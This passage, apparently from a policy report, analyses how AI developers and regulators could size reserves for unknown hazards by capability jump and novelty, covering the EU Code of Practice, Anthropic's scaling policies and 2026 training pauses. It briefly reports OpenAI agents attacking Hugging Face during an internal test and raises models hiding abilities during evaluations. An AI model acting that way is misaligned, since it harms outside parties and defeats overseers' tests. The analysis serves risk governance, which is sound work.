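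Each feature should raise the margin ratio only if it increases missed risk more than known risk, which wider deployment may not do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the estimated harm from misuse by an exposure factor that depends on the kind of access. The factor is 1 for a model available through a public interface, below 1 for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify. If doubling the exposure doubles both known and missed risk, the ratio stays the same. The ratio should rise if the new users do things that the assessors' list does not cover, as people probably will when a tool for programmers becomes available to everyone.

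To apply the weight to the three releases from the running example, suppose that the small update lets the model use software tools without supervision for the first time, the ordinary new model has no unusual features, and the developer rushed the large jump to beat a competitor. The novelty ratios below borrow from NASA's table by analogy. The capability-only column uses the compounding rule, in which the ratio doubles every 3 index points.

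| Release | Reserve from capability alone | Novelty ratio | Novelty-weighted reserve | Limit on known risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small update with unsupervised tool use | 24 | 2 | 67 | 33 |
| Ordinary new model | 33 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Large jump made in haste | 72 | 4 | 80 | 20 |

If each release had 40 units of known risk, the small update and the ordinary model would pass under the capability-only rule, which sets their limits at 76 and 67 units. Only the ordinary model would pass under the novelty-weighted rule. The developer would have to reduce the small update's known risk to 33 units or release it without the new tool use.

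That option is one advantage of the rule. A developer that changes one thing at a time needs a smaller reserve than one that changes everything at once, and has a better chance of working out what caused any problem. The developer of the large jump also has an incentive to improve. If it put safety ahead of schedule and encouraged staff to object, then under the same time pressure it would match the imaginary shuttle programme, with a ratio of 2 and a reserve of 67 units.

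The results depend heavily on how the planner combines the features. Suppose the ratio starts at 0.25 and a release has all five features. If each feature doubles the ratio, it reaches 8, so the reserve is 89 units and the limit on known risk is 11. If each adds 0.75, the ratio reaches 4, so the reserve is 80 units and the limit is 20. NASA's table gives no basis for choosing between the two methods. The features also overlap. A large capability jump often causes old tests to stop discriminating, so counting both may increase the reserve twice for the same novelty.

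The rule's other weakness is that it relies on judgement. Someone must decide whether a training method is new or whether a team was rushed, and a developer will usually prefer the answer that requires a smaller reserve. The FAA's burden of proof would help. A release would start with the ratio for a novel system, and the developer would have to produce evidence for a lower one. That would also give some protection against updates like the one to GPT-4o, which caused trouble despite a small capability jump.

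### Four ways to measure a capability jump

The capability jump looks like the easiest of the five features to measure, but each of the main yardsticks measures something slightly different.

**Effective compute** is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a new model is trained with 4 times the computing power of the old one, and its methods need only a third as much power for the same result, its effective compute is 12 times as high. Some developers have used such multiples to decide when to repeat their safety tests. The measure has no upper limit, and developers can calculate it before training ends. But it measures what goes into training, so it does not reflect tools the developer adds afterwards, or shifts in behaviour like those that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

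Adjusting for better methods is also hardest when the methods have changed most. Researchers can compare two methods by how much computing power each needs to reach the same test result, but this comparison has no clear answer if the new method produces an ability that the old one never reaches at any affordable scale.

**The Epoch Capabilities Index**, which the three-release example uses, measures results instead of inputs. It combines many benchmarks, so a quirk in any one of them affects it less. But a single number may not show where a model has improved. A model that improves by 3 points in every area could have the same score as one that improves a great deal only at hacking, although the second is much more likely to be dangerous in a new way.

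**METR's time horizon** is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It comes closer than the index to measuring autonomy, because longer tasks usually require more planning and more recovery from mistakes. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Suppose one model's true horizon is 20 hours and its successor's is 80. The horizon has doubled twice, but a planner could safely conclude only that both values are above 16 hours.

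Even a published value may leave the size of the reserve unclear. METR reported three values for GPT‑5.6 Sol in June 2026 and did not regard them as robust. Under a rule that added to the reserve for every doubling, the amount added would depend on which value the planner picked. If the highest value were four times the lowest, choosing it would count as two more doublings.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT‑6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The model scored 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

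A planner can use both scores. The jump from one model to the next should be measured with the standard harness, since otherwise a change of software would look like a change of model. But if the developer will release the model with its own software, the assessment of the model's capabilities should use that software. The gap of 37 percentage points also supports treating new tools as a separate feature, because only the software changed.

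### Whether measurement fails most after the largest jumps

Any test with a maximum score eventually stops distinguishing between strong models, and a large jump is more likely to reach that point than a small one. The problem begins before a model gets every question right. Many statistical models of test results assume that a score rises with ability C along an S-shaped curve, where D is the difficulty of the test:

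score = 1 / (1 + e^−(C − D))

On this curve, going from 50 to 51 percent takes an increase in ability of 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 percent takes 0.70, about 18 times as much. A single lucky guess or faulty question near the top of the scale can therefore change the estimated ability substantially.

The resulting error tends to make the reserve too small. Suppose the available tests cannot measure anything more than 5 points above the last fully assessed model. They measure the small update and the ordinary model accurately, so those reserves are unaffected. But they score the ten-point jump, for which the planner wanted the largest reserve, as only 5 points. Its reserve falls from 40 units to 25 under the additive rule and from 72 to 44 under the compounding rule.

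Ordinary measurement noise affects every release, but it also matters more after a large jump if the ratio compounds. A reading one point too high lowers the limit on known risk from 76 units to 72 for the small update, a cut of about 6 percent, and from 28 units to 24 for the large jump, a cut of about 16 percent.

After a large jump, planners may be unable to tell whether a model improved by 10 points or 20, but a test that suddenly becomes too easy is strong evidence that the improvement was large. That is enough information for a rule with a few broad grades, though a formula that sets a different reserve for every index point can't work without the exact number. If a score is off the scale, the planner can assign the release to the highest grade and keep it there until someone builds a harder test.

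This is why the list of novelty features should include tests that no longer distinguish between models, even though this feature overlaps with capability. It adds nothing while the tests still work, because the capability score largely determines the reserve, but when they fail it gives the planner a reason to hold a large reserve even though the measured jump looks modest.

Anterola and colleagues suggest a different use for capability measurements. For AI that automates AI research, they would measure progress, establish its usual rate, and check whether a new model breaks the trend. This is a reasonable way to detect acceleration, but it does not measure how much assessors have yet to examine. If developers made ten-point jumps every few months, such jumps would become the trend and no longer break it, although each would bring as many unexamined capabilities as the first. A model released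 after a long pause could also be on trend and still be ten points beyond anything assessors had studied.

The trend is more useful for judging how much time people have to find hazards between releases, and therefore how much missed risk carries over from one model to the next. A planner would want to measure both the size of each jump and the speed of the trend, and could raise the reserve for either.

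## Whether frontier releases should carry larger reserves than incremental ones

AI developers already treat large and small releases differently, mainly in how much they test them. A larger reserve would add to the burden on large releases by requiring a model that had moved further from its predecessors to meet a lower limit on known risk, even if it had passed the same tests as a model that had moved less. A frontier release, such as the ten-point jump in the running example, goes well beyond any model its developer has fully assessed, while an incremental release, such as the one-point update, stays close to one.

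### The safety margin in the EU code

The European Union's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it, according to the European Commission in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could enforce the Act from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

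Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers first define tiers for each systemic risk they have identified, based mainly on what a model can do. They must always include four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They then decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for uncertainty about where the risk comes from, how well the developer has assessed it, and whether the safeguards will work.

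One of the measure's examples of uncertainty about the assessment, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", comes close to an unknown-hazard reserve. If a developer's past assessments had found only half of the risk that later came to light, its margin ratio would be 1, which would justify reserving 50 of the 100 units. But the measure does not require developers to calculate how accurate their past assessments were.

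Measure 4.1 does not specify a number for the margin, and a number would often be impossible to apply. Elsewhere, the Code lets developers rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical" instead of estimating a probability, and a percentage cannot be subtracted from those ratings.

A margin on each named risk also can't serve as a reserve for unnamed ones. Suppose a developer allows 25 units for each of the four compulsory risks, for a target of 100, and keeps each estimate at 20. The estimated total is 80, 20 below the target. If weak tests have understated each risk by 5 units, the actual total is already 100, and any unlisted hazard pushes it over the target. A developer could hold a separate reserve when it judges the overall risk, but the measure does not require one.

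The measure also does not mention the size of the capability jump. A developer could still argue that a wide margin is appropriate for a large jump. The chapter's opening principles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, would support this, because they stress precaution where the data do not yet permit a complete assessment. Under the same principles, developers need not repeat assessments that still apply, which favours lighter treatment of small updates. Developers must explain their margins to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, so officials can at least check whether larger jumps get wider margins.

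### When a new model counts as similar to an old one

The Code draws a clearer line between large and small releases with its category of "similarly safe or safer" models. A developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model", one systemic risk at a time. Appendix 2 lists the conditions, and Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial web edition, reproduces it in full.

To serve as a reference, a model must have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about its design and behaviour, and have no other reason to think its risk unacceptable. The new model then qualifies as similarly safe if it meets three conditions:

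1. After looking for systemic risks, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant benchmarks, which cover both general abilities and those specific to the risk. The developer may disregard negligible errors and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe that it has increased.

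Here too the developer must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model, and again the Code gives no number. A model that qualifies for every identified risk is exempt from the six-monthly reports the Code otherwise requires for a developer's most capable models. The developer can also give outside evaluators less access after release.

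The second condition covers every relevant benchmark, so a model that improves only at hacking fails it, even if its overall capability score hardly changes. But the first and third conditions depend on what the developer can foresee, so they can't cover hazards that nobody has thought of. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic could meet all three conditions if no benchmark measured flattery. Qualifying as similarly safe is therefore a reason to reduce the reserve, but not to eliminate it.

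Small changes in capability can still lead to a full reassessment. Measure 7.6 of the Code lists grounds for one that include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss. If the developer makes such a change deliberately and it materially undermines the case for the model's safety, the developer must finish the reassessment before putting the changed model on the market. These grounds overlap heavily with the features in a novelty-weighted rule, and a planner could use the same list to decide when to increase the reserve.

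### How Anthropic's triggers changed

Anthropic has revised its policy on catastrophic risk several times since 2023. The first version included a numerical margin, but not for unknown hazards.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for dangerous capabilities every time effective compute rose fourfold, and every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous, and aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the warning and the danger.

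Suppose the warning sign appears at an effective compute of 100 and the dangerous capability at 600. A model tested at 99 passes. The warning sign appears in the next test, at 396, and the developer can then increase compute 1.5-fold before reaching 600. If the true buffer between the warning sign and the dangerous capability were threefold rather than sixfold, the model would become dangerous at 300, before the second test.

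The buffer guarded against overshooting a known threshold between tests. It did not cover unknown hazards, because nobody can design a warning sign for an unidentified capability. Anthropic also suggested that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of effective compute, or a larger buffer. Such a margin would grow with a model's level of danger rather than with the size of the jump from the previous model.

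A year later, the company could not confirm the buffer. In an October 2024 review included in its version history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold figure. It could not predict buffers confidently with its methods, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. That reasoning is weakest when a large jump breaks the smooth pattern, which is also when a buffer would matter most.

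The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in its May 2025 form, compared each new model with the last one that had been comprehensively assessed. The new model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable", which meant either a fourfold rise in effective compute on relevant tests or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar techniques. The company used calendar time for these improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect. A model below both thresholds needed no further testing unless the officer responsible for the policy asked for it.

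The comprehensive assessment also had to make a compelling case that no threat left out of the evaluations carried substantial risk. This requirement applied to large jumps but not small ones, and it came close to requiring assessors to show that missed risk was small. However, assessors can show how hard they looked for other threats but cannot show that none exist. Ten missed hazards of 4 units each would also add up to 40 units, even though each might be too small to call substantial.

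Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, has a different schedule. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with every release, covering all its publicly released models and some internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model, it must publish one within 30 days of determining that certain risks significantly exceed those of earlier models. The policy gives no number for "significantly".

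The reports also have no fixed limit on total risk. Each one assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. To add a reserve for unknown hazards, a planner would first have to set such a limit, then subtract the reserve from it.

Covering internal models matters because a reserve that applied only at release would come too late for some hazards. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the model behind most of the attack was not a public product. To be in place before the attack, the reserve would have had to apply when the agents first got tools and a network connection.

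| Rule | What calls for a new or fuller assessment | Point of comparison | Number for unknown hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Material changes in the model, its tools or its use; every six months for the most capable models | The model's own last assessment, or a safe reference model | None |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | Fourfold rise in effective compute; every three months | The previous test | None; a sixfold buffer below known thresholds |
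| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold rise in effective compute; six months of other improvements | The last comprehensively assessed model | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Every three to six months; a significantly more capable model | All models with published risk analyses | None |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also bases safeguards on the capability level a model has reached, using High and Critical thresholds. Such thresholds can miss a jump, because a ten-point gain that stays between two thresholds does not trigger stronger safeguards, even though a one-point gain that crosses one does. By signing the Code, Google and OpenAI committed to its safety margin, but they too can meet that commitment without stating a reserve for unknown hazards.

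### Why a frontier model might need more

A frontier model has no record of use. People have tried its predecessor in millions of ways, and some of what they found will apply to the new model, but nobody has tried the things that only the new model can do. There are also few comparable models to use in estimating its total risk. US launch regulators start from a pessimistic estimate when they have this little evidence about a new rocket.

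A developer catching up with its rivals may have better evidence, because its largest jump ever may only bring it level with a competitor's model that millions of people already use. If that model has caused no catastrophe, that is some evidence about the risk at that general level of capability, but little about the new model's own tendencies or safeguards. The Code allows a developer to use a reference model only if the developer knows enough about that model's architecture, behaviour and safeguards, which will usually limit it to its own models.

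One argument against larger reserves for frontier releases is that these models get the most scrutiny. If a developer spends ten times as long looking for hazards in a large jump as in a small update, it may miss no more in the large one. A strict limit may also keep people on an older model with worse safeguards, or lead the developer to use the new model internally for longer, where fewer outsiders can examine it. These are reasons for reducing the reserve when the evidence supports it, but they don't justify starting with a small one, because the developer cannot know in advance that the extra scrutiny will be enough.

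A larger reserve also makes sense only if missed risk grows faster than known risk. If the two grow in proportion, the frontier model's known risk will already be harder to bring under the limit.

### What an incremental release inherits

An incremental release can usually rely on evidence from its predecessor, but only if the old tests still apply and people will use the new model in much the same way. A planner could weight that evidence between 0 and 1, as the FAA's draft guidance does with a rocket's past flights:

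reserve = old reserve − a × reduction earned + allowance for the new jump

Here a is the share of the old evidence that still applies. Suppose a developer initially held a reserve of 40 units for a ten-point jump, and a year of use and testing justified cutting it by 25 units, to 15. The developer now plans another release, with an allowance of 3 units for each new index point.

| Share of old evidence that still applies | Reserve for a one-point update | Reserve for another ten-point jump |
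|---|---|---|
| All of it | 18 | 45 |
| 60 percent | 28 | 55 |
| None | 43 | 70 |

With the same evidence, the ten-point jump always needs 27 more units of reserve than the one-point update. Losing all the inherited evidence adds almost as much, 25 units. A one-point update that invalidates the old evidence therefore needs 43 units, 2 fewer than the 45 needed for a ten-point jump for which all of it still holds. A planner who sorted releases into "frontier" and "incremental" by capability alone would give these two releases very different reserves.

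The second case is unlikely, since a ten-point jump will usually make some old tests too easy and open up new uses. The first case is more realistic. A developer might take a model that people have used only for conversation and let it run software for days without supervision. The earlier conversations would still be good evidence of how the model behaves in conversation, but they would provide little evidence of what it does on the third day of a task.

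It is difficult to judge how much of the evidence from earlier models applies to a new one. Under the FAA's burden of proof, no body of evidence would count until the developer showed that it was relevant. Repeating a sample of the old tests on the new model would help, because if those results change, other findings may not carry over either.

### Splitting a large jump into small ones

A reserve that grows with the jump gives developers a reason to make jumps look small. Under the additive rule, which requires 10 units plus 3 for each index point, a single ten-point jump needs a reserve of 40 units. If the developer makes the same progress in ten one-point releases and compares each with its predecessor, no release needs more than 13. Under the compounding rule, the single jump needs 72 units and each smaller release needs no more than 24.

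The gain disappears if the planner measures every release from the last fully assessed model:

| Release in the series | Additive, from predecessor | Additive, from last full assessment | Compounding, from predecessor | Compounding, from last full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 13 | 13 | 24 | 24 |
| 3rd | 13 | 19 | 24 | 33 |
| 5th | 13 | 25 | 24 | 44 |
| 7th | 13 | 31 | 24 | 56 |
| 10th | 13 | 40 | 24 | 72 |

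Suppose each release has 65 units of known risk. Under the additive rule, a ten-point jump fails because its limit is 60. If the developer splits that jump into ten small releases and compares each with its predecessor, all ten pass because the limit for each is 87. If the developer instead compares each with the last full assessment, the first eight pass and the ninth fails. Under the compounding rule, the fourth fails.

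Anthropic's second version compared each release with the last comprehensively assessed model. If each release used 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, none would come near a fourfold increase over its predecessor. But effective compute would rise to 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and then 5.1 times that of the last assessed model, so the fourth release would need a new assessment. A developer could still stop just short of fourfold, but only once before the next release triggered an assessment.

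Developers can also split a release by feature. They might launch a model in January, connect it to new tools in February, and open it to many more users in March. Under the version of the novelty-weighted rule in which the ratio starts at 0.25 and doubles with each of five novel features, a release with all five needs a reserve of 89 units. Five releases with one feature each need only 33 units each if the developer compares each one only with the release before it. If the features accumulate until the next full assessment, the reserves are 33, 50, 67, 80 and 89 units.

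Splitting a jump into smaller releases can be a way to avoid the rule, but it can also make hazards easier to find. If people use and study each release before the next one arrives, they can find some hazards while the steps are still small. The planner should want developers to do this. Measuring from the last full assessment encourages it, because a developer that completes an assessment after the fifth release needs a reserve of 25 units for the tenth instead of 40. Giving each small step its own version number does not by itself reduce the reserve.

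### What counts as a full assessment

If a full assessment resets the measured capability jump to zero, developers have a reason to do as little as possible in each assessment. They could call a quick review a full assessment, and again avoid the larger reserve by splitting a large jump into several small releases.

Anthropic's current policy is somewhat exposed to this problem. The company compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card (the document that accompanies a model's release). If ten small releases each had such an analysis and none was significantly more capable than the one before, none would trigger a separate analysis. The regular Risk Reports limit the problem because they cover every public model, whether or not it was a large step. The company has also used a fixed point of comparison. When it launched Claude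 Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than that one, so a series of small steps would not have avoided the promise.

The EU Code makes it harder for a series of small gains to add up without a full assessment. On a strict reading, a model that skipped parts of the assessment because it was similarly safe can't become the reference for the next model, because it hasn't completed a full assessment itself. Ten successive models could each skip those parts only if each was a minor gain over the same reference. The exception for models released before July 2025 makes little difference at the frontier, because a model that scores no higher than one of those is now far behind.

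The Code does not require developers to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a full assessment of a small update may consist largely of old work. Reusing work that still applies is sensible, but the planner should reset the measured jump only for the parts that assessors examined again. If they repeated the cyber tests and reused everything else, the measured jump in other areas should keep growing.

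Even a thorough assessment will miss some hazards, so resetting the jump to zero afterward makes the reserve slightly too small. Under the additive rule, only the base of 10 units is left to cover the missed hazards.

### Bundling many changes into one release

If every release must meet the same fixed requirement, such as an assessment that takes as long for a small update as for a large jump, developers have the opposite incentive, to save up changes and release them together. The second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a target of about a month for completing a comprehensive assessment and the decision based on it. At that rate, assessing ten updates separately would take ten months of work, while assessing them together would take one.

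Releasing many new capabilities at once makes dangerous combinations harder to find. Ten new capabilities that arrive together form 45 pairs in which assessors have studied neither capability. If they arrive in two groups of five, there are 20 such pairs, 10 in each group.

| Number of equal releases | Pairs in which both capabilities are new | Assessment time at one month each | Combined additive reserve if all the models stay in use |
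|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1 month | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 months | 50 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 months | 80 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 months | 130 |

Going from one release to two removes 25 of the 45 pairs and adds one month of assessment, while going from five to ten removes only 5 pairs and adds five months. If every pair is equally likely to be dangerous and assessors learn enough between releases, a few medium-sized steps could capture most of the benefit of many small ones.

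The last column shows another fixed amount, the base of 10 units that the additive rule reserves for each release. If all ten models stay in use and share one target of 100 units, their reserves add up to 130, and the developer could not keep them all in service no matter how safe they seemed. A single large jump would need a reserve of only 40, so the developer would do better to bundle the releases. If each model replaces the last, only one base applies and this reason to bundle disappears. A planner could also hold one base for everything a developer has in use. Anthropic's Risk Reports would be a natural place to set it because they cover all the company's public models together.

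A threshold can encourage developers both to split releases and to bundle them. The second version of Anthropic's policy required no comprehensive assessment for a rise in effective compute of less than fourfold, so a developer had a reason to stop just short of that. A fivefold rise and a twentyfold rise each required one assessment, so a developer that already had to do one had little reason not to add more compute. A reserve that rises with the jump would offset the incentive to bundle, since the larger release would also have to meet a lower limit on known risk.

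Repairs need separate treatment, because if fixing a dangerous fault requires the same month of assessment as adding a new feature, the developer may hold the fix back until the next large release. Under the Code's similar-model category, a repair that adds no capability can go through less assessment. The planner would still want a check that the repair did only what the developer intended.

Reporting on a fixed schedule, as Anthropic does, largely avoids the problem because the number of reports doesn't depend on the number of releases. But developers need to update the reserve between reports. If a developer reports every six months and releases a one-point update every month, it will be six points past its last report when the next is due. Under the additive rule, its reserve should have risen from 13 units after the first update to 28 after the sixth.

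## When testing, staged release or delay is better than a larger reserve

A reserve lowers the actual risk only if it leads engineers to reduce known hazards or the developer to cancel the release. Unknown hazards stay in the model unless a safeguard against known ones happens to cover them too. Open-ended testing, release to a few users, and delay can all help people find unknown hazards, which could justify a smaller reserve.

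### What an oversized reserve costs

Raising the reserve from 20 units to 80 cuts the allowance for known hazards from 80 units to 20. Suppose a model has 80 units of known risk and 80 of missed risk, and a team has 12 months to reduce the risk. Each month, the team can either remove 5 units of known risk or find and remove 6 units of missed risk.

| How the team spends the year | Known risk | Missed risk | Total | With a reserve of 20 | With a reserve of 80 |
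|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety work | 80 | 80 | 160 | Passes | Passes only after 60 units of cuts |
| Reducing known hazards | 20 | 80 | 100 | Passes | Passes |
| Searching for missed hazards | 80 | 8 | 88 | Passes | Passes only after 60 units of cuts |

The larger reserve blocks the safest version of the model along with the most dangerous. A team that has to satisfy it will spend the whole year on hazards it can already measure. The smaller reserve leaves the team free to search for unknown hazards, but it also lets the developer release the model without doing anything.

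A strict limit can also discourage people from looking for hazards. If a developer has 18 units of known risk and a limit of 20, finding a new 10-unit hazard blocks a release that would otherwise have passed, until engineers fix the hazard. A planner could remove this penalty by moving the 10 units from the reserve to the known hazards, which would raise the limit to 30 and the known risk to 28. But NASA's scheme doesn't allow such transfers, and finding one hazard can be a sign that more remain.

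The main reply to these objections is that a planner who sets no reserve is still estimating missed risk, at zero. Approving a release with 100 units of known risk is correct only if that estimate is right. A reserve of R units is closer to the truth than zero whenever missed risk is more than R/2. A reserve of 20 is therefore a better estimate than zero if missed risk is above 10 units, but a reserve of 80 is better than zero only if missed risk is above 40. This means a small reserve needs little evidence, and a large one needs much more. A planner may still choose to err on the high side, because a catastrophe is worse than a late product.

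### Whether threats nobody understands justify stopping

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that developers treat unexamined risk as if it were small enough to ignore. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay as their own view. The writers reviewed policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued between December 2023 and March 2025, some of which the companies have since replaced.

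A paper reviewing five AI developer policies compares frontier development to crossing a minefield, where people need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones they still can't detect. It finds that most of the policies attempt the first task, some make a start on the second, and the third is largely absent. None of the five policies states how much risk the developer would accept after applying its safeguards.

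Collman and colleagues' clearest example is persuasion. In its policy, Anthropic said that people didn't understand highly persuasive models well enough for the company to make commitments about them. The policy required a case that no threat outside its evaluations carried substantial risk, and they reply that poor understanding can't support that case. An estimate that the probability of catastrophe from persuasion was below a stated figure could support it, even if the estimate were partly a guess, because others could criticise it and the developer could update it.

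They also raise the possibility that a highly capable model could hide its abilities during a test, which would make a low score weaker evidence of low ability after a large jump. Tests would then be least reliable for the releases that most need them.

Collman and colleagues, though, expect that an honest estimate of total risk would show that developers should stop, so for them a number would probably not lead to a well-chosen reserve. On the 100-unit scale, known and missed risk would together exceed 100 units, and a larger reserve would not lower that total.

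On the contrary view, unknown hazards are a valid concern but don't justify stopping by themselves. Anyone can say that a technology might have hazards nobody has thought of, and the claim applies equally to weak and strong models. To persuade a government or developer to stop, critics would have to show that such a hazard could cause a catastrophe before existing safeguards took effect. Defenders of the policies add that specific commitments, even incomplete ones, give critics something to check. The danger is that governments will write rules for the hazards with the best evidence and never extend them to the rest.

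A total risk target makes the disagreement more precise. If the target is 100 units and a model has 60 units of known risk, stopping requires evidence that missed risk exceeds 40 units, while holding some reserve requires only evidence that it exceeds zero. Collman and colleagues have a strong argument for holding a reserve, but they don't offer an estimate that would justify stopping.

### How developers commit to looking

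Planners would have less need for a reserve if developers searched thoroughly for unknown hazards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 developers' policies on 65 criteria. One criterion covers open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for new kinds of harm instead of checking for those on a list. Red teaming by the developer's own staff counts for 70 percent of that score, and red teaming by outside testers counts for 30 percent. Another criterion covers watching for new risks after release and adding them to the developer's assessments.

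| Developer | Open-ended search for unknown risks | Monitoring for new risks after release |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 5% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% |
| Meta | 0% | 63% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | 0% | 10% |
| Anthropic, xAI | 0% | 5% |
| Magic, Naver | 0% | 0% |

A score of 10 percent means that a policy barely acknowledges the subject. Amazon and G42 mentioned that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentioned that it might test for emerging ones, but none described a process for finding a new category of hazard. Meta scored much higher on monitoring because it planned periodic exercises to identify new threats and was prepared to add new areas of risk. But its process for adding them starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, which may be too late.

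OpenAI's policy used to include a dedicated programme for identifying new categories of risk and an acknowledgement that its list of them was almost certainly incomplete.

These scores measure written commitments, not what developers do. The researchers gave no credit for practices described only in research papers or in the documents that accompany models, and they note that Anthropic had published work on open-ended red teaming in 2022. They scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, not its replacement. Developers may therefore have been searching despite the zeros, but a regulator could not have relied on these policies to justify a smaller reserve, because a developer could have stopped searching without breaking them.

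### What each alternative does to missed risk

Open-ended testing reveals missed risks before customers use the model, so engineers can reduce them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends such testing to find risks that the existing literature doesn't cover. It also recommends safety margins for uncertain estimates, so it treats testing and margins as complements.

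Releasing the model to a few users exposes it to people with ideas the testers didn't have, while limiting the harm it can do. Delay alone only postpones missed risks. It helps if people use the time to search for those risks, build safeguards, or repair systems the model could attack.

Suppose a model has 30 units of known risk and an estimated 80 units of missed risk. The total is 110, so the release fails. The developer can cut known risk by 10 units or try an alternative such as testing or a limited release. Suppose testing finds a quarter of the missed risk, a limited release finds half, and engineers then remove three quarters of the risk found.

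| Action | Known risk | Missed risk, and so the reserve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut known risk by 10 units | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Open-ended testing | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| Limited release | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Delay with no other work | 30 | 80 | 110 |

The limited release leaves twice as much known risk as the direct cut, but a lower total. If the trial lasts three months and involves 5 percent of the eventual users, and risk is proportional to use, the trial adds 110 × 0.05 × 0.25, or about 1.4 units of risk. The model can then go on wide release with a reserve of 40 units instead of 80. The trial has to find only about 17 percent of the missed risk to bring the total down to 100.

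In practice, the planner sees what the trial found but not what share of the missed risk that was. Three months at 5 percent of full use amounts to 1.25 percent of a year's full use. If a hazard would produce 200 visible warning signs a year at full use, the chance of seeing at least one in the trial is 92 percent. If it would produce only one a year, the chance is about 1.2 percent. A trial with no warning signs can therefore justify a smaller reserve for hazards that give frequent minor warnings, but it provides almost no evidence about hazards that rarely give any.

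Testers can sometimes estimate how many hazards they have missed by having two teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 12 hazards and the other finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it probably found about half of all hazards, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about 4. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if some hazards are hard for everyone to find, and it doesn't account for how dangerous the hazards are.

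Testing can also cover hazards that are too dangerous to try out. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a yearly AI version of the US government exercise in which insurers estimate what imaginary terrorist attacks would cost. At least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year. The exercise is cheap but slow, since a developer that released a model every two months would release six between scenarios. The insurers also don't estimate how likely an attack is, so a planner would still need a probability.

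Tests of a capable model can themselves cause harm, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic has temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access, according to *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. This removes a danger, but assessors also learn less about how the models behave online.

### The pauses and limited releases of 2026

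OpenAI and Anthropic used all three alternatives in the second half of 2026.

| Case | Trigger | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | An incident and early evidence of a dangerous capability | Two weeks of work on isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI limits the release of GPT‑6 Astra, September | A capability threshold | A planned expansion within days, with limits on cyber use |
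| OpenAI pauses training again, September | An incident | Repairs after agents tested the new defences |
| OpenAI holds back GPT‑6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal tests | The release of GPT‑6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic delays training its next model, November | Plans for a more capable generation | Not over by early December; training due to start in January 2027 |

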